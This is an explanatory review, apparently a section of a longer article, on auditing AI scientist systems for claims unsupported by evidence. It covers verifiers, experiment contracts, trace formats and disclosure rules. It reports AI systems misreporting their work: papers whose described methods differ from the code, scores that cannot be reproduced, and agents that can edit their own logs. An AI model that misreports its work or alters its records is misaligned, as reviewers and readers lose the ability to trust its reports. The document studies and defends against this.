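A program checks that the evidence exists and that the main score comes from the selected run. This guards against the error in The AI Scientist v2's papers. A language model then looks for contradictory or exaggerated claims, and another step corrects, softens or drops them. If too few claims have support after two rounds, the system can stop without writing a paper.

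Turning the outline into prose can introduce errors, so a second check, the Claim Verifier, compares the finished draft with the tagged evidence. The system rewrites sentences that don't match and removes claims it can't support. It releases the paper only if no serious problem remains. It strips the tags from the final version, so readers can't click from a number to its source as they can in data-to-paper.

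The Claim Verifier checks a number, with a 5% tolerance, against the tagged log line and up to three lines on either side. If the log lists two methods' scores on neighbouring lines, the verifier could accept one method's score as the other's.

Of the 639 numerical claims in 15 papers, 627 (98.1%) passed, and the team found at most four real mismatches among the other 12. But the system audited its own output with the same verifier that had already helped to correct the drafts, so a high pass rate is expected. A tag pointing to the wrong quantity could pass both during correction and in the audit.

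The team's other audit, which doesn't depend on the tags, covered 15 papers from each of five systems, all using Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on the same five optimisation tasks. The team reran each submitted program with the benchmark's scoring program and compared the result with the main score in the paper. It left out one task, whose score depends on the speed of the computer. Language models also judged whether each paper described the method in the code.

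| System | Main score reproduced | Method matches the code |
|---|---|---|
| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 | 14 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 5 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 12 of 15 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 3 of 15 |
| The AI Scientist v2 | 5 of 12 | 5 of 15 |

DeepScientist has no comparable evidence tags but did almost as well on the main score, so a system can get its most important number right without them. A failure on that score doesn't always mean that a paper misreported its result, because some of AutoResearchClaw's programs crashed when the team ran them alone, without files they needed.

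ScientistOne's lead is clearer in the second column, though AI-Researcher came close. The team warns against using this column to judge The AI Scientist v2, which was designed for a different type of task. In ScientistOne's one failure, the paper described "LLM-guided evolutionary search", but the code never called a language model. The system's own verifier missed the mismatch, and the later audit found it.

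This audit is more independent than the tag check, but the same team built ScientistOne, chose the tests and adapted the four competing systems to the tasks. People confirmed the failures in the score comparison, but nobody searched systematically for failures the audit missed.

### Contracts for the experiment

A system can correctly copy a number from a different experiment than the one the paper describes. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) give an example from their system, XCIENTIST, in *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim*. The plan was to improve a traffic-forecasting model by adding corrections to its predictions. The first version of the code replaced the model instead. If the paper on this experiment had kept the original description, its score would have been real but would not have measured the effect of the corrections.

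To catch such changes, XCIENTIST writes a contract for each stage of the experiment. The contract lists what the stage has to do, which files it must produce and how to check them. One agent does the work, and a separate validator inspects the files instead of relying on a written statement that the work is finished. If the validator rejects the files, the agent tries again, up to a set limit. If the files still fail at that limit, the system records the stage as incomplete.

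The system also requires a way to switch off each component of a new method and a test of the method without it. If that test is missing, the paper should credit the improvement to the whole method, not to the component. XCIENTIST saves raw results separately from the agents' reports and keeps the code, the failed checks and the repairs.

The check on the finished text is less strict. An auditing model compares function names, settings and results with the files and gives the article a score out of 100. The system revises the article until it scores above 90, for at most three rounds, so revision can end with known faults still in the draft. Wang and colleagues say the score doesn't guarantee that every claim is correct.

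The approach was tested by auditing records from XCIENTIST and three other systems on three research tasks. A language model extracted each system's main claims and searched the files for support, and programs recalculated numbers and checked quotations. The table adds up the published counts for claims about experimental results.

| System | Claims | Confirmed mismatches | Too little evidence to decide |
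|---|---|---|---|
| XCIENTIST | 137 | 1 | 7 (5%) |
| EvoScientist | 56 | 0 | 18 (32%) |
| InternAgent-1.5 | 56 | 2 | 23 (41%) |
| The AI Scientist v2 | 59 | 4 | 11 (19%) |

Wang and colleagues combine the last two columns into a "claim drift rate", which makes missing evidence look like error. EvoScientist has a high rate on these claims but no confirmed mismatches. XCIENTIST does better mainly because an auditor can find its evidence.

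The team then had GPT-6 Astra search more widely for evidence on all 198 undecided cases, including those about methods and earlier research. It found support for 135 and mismatches in 35, leaving 28 undecided. Only one of XCIENTIST's 26 undecided cases was a mismatch, compared with 34 of 172 for the other systems. People reviewed 20 cases from the audit and changed six verdicts, all in favour of the claim. In five of those six, they had found execution records or results that the automatic audit lacked.

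XCIENTIST's developers ran the audit themselves, as ScientistOne's did, and they knew how XCIENTIST organises its files. Each system was judged on its own claims, which differed in number and content. The audit also can't show whether the contracts or some other part of XCIENTIST caused the difference in results.

### A common format for claims and evidence

Each of these systems stores its evidence differently, so an outside auditor has to learn a new layout for each one. *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (Yin, Du and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common format. Existing tools can record every call to a language model, but these logs don't show which result supports which sentence in the paper.

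In the proposed format, every claim has its own entry, with a link that gives the evidence file, the position in the file and the value found there. When a checker compares the claim with that value, it adds its verdict and version number. In one example, a draft reports 87.4, but the metrics file contains 84.7. The entry would hold both values and the failed check, so a reviewer could list all the failed claims and find this one without reading the full log.

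Software can add entries to the trace but not change old ones. If the agent corrects the number to 84.7, the earlier claim and its failed check remain visible. Each claim in the final paper must have a link to evidence, a failed check or a label saying it is unsupported.

Yin and colleagues acknowledge that their format wouldn't prevent fabrication, since a trace can accurately record a bad measurement or a poor checker's verdict. They suggest testing whether reviewers find unsupported claims faster with the traces, but report no such test.

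In October 2026, Alfaqeeh and colleagues noted that the proposal described a number checker without implementing or evaluating it. Their own checker needs no special trace. Some other projects have built or planned related tools:

- *AIPOCH Open-Science* (2026) presents a working research program that exports a session as a package and cites the proposal by Yin and colleagues. It ties each review to one version of a file, so a later version doesn't inherit the approval.
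- *From Prose to Properties* (2026) presents ARATest, which adds executable tests to claims in a structured research folder.
- *Paper Pilot* (2026) outlines a scheme that would link every reported number to its code version, data, seed and logs, but its developers have not yet built a machine-readable version.

None of these fully implements the proposed trace. The AIPOCH Open-Science developers tested their package on a session with a wrong result, a reviewed correction, a later unreviewed change and a planned step that never ran, and the package kept all four distinct. But all seven of the test's inspection questions could also be answered from an ordinary folder with thorough documentation, so the package's format has not yet been shown to be better than careful record-keeping.

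### Requiring the logs and code

Luo and colleagues found that their model auditor did much better with the logs and code than with the paper alone, and they want journals and conferences to require both for AI-generated papers. Yin and colleagues recommend similar minimum requirements to conferences, journals, benchmarks and software developers, including lasting identifiers for results and explicit links between claims and evidence. They don't name a venue that has adopted these rules, and it is unclear whether any journal or conference was enforcing such a requirement by October 2026.

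Agents4Science published audits of its submitted code in 2025, but it accepted papers whose files were too incomplete for FabScore to assess most of their claims. The benchmark *Into the Unknown* went further and released all the files from every run, which allowed Alfaqeeh and colleagues to trace individual numbers.

Storage is one objection to a general rule, since some submissions to that benchmark exceeded 10 GB. Yin and colleagues suggest keeping only identifiers and hashes for most files, with detailed links for selected claims. A common type of hash takes 32 bytes, so hashes for a million files would need only 32 MB. Someone still has to keep the result files behind the published numbers.

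Some records contain patient data or trade secrets. Yin and colleagues would let researchers hide the contents of a file but not the fact that it exists, so that a reviewer can distinguish private evidence from missing evidence. AIPOCH Open-Science already marks withheld files this way. It also won't withhold a file if the same content appears in evidence that must stay in the package. A reviewer still can't check a number against a hidden file, so a journal would need to give a trusted auditor confidential access.

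The time reviewers spend may be the hardest burden to reduce. If each number took two minutes to check, a reviewer would need almost five hours for the 147 or so that the rule-based checker extracts from an average paper in *Into the Unknown*. Yin and colleagues reply that a reviewer could concentrate on a few high-risk claims and those that failed an automatic check. That would save time, but the reviewer would depend on the checker to find the errors.

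Disclosure can also help honest researchers, since most of the undecided claims in the audit by Wang and colleagues turned out to have support once someone found more evidence. Rules like FabScore's give researchers an incentive to withhold code. Requiring disclosure would remove that incentive, because an editor could return a paper without code as incomplete. Agents can often edit their own logs, so a disclosure rule would work better if it also required a list of runs from software that the agent can't change.
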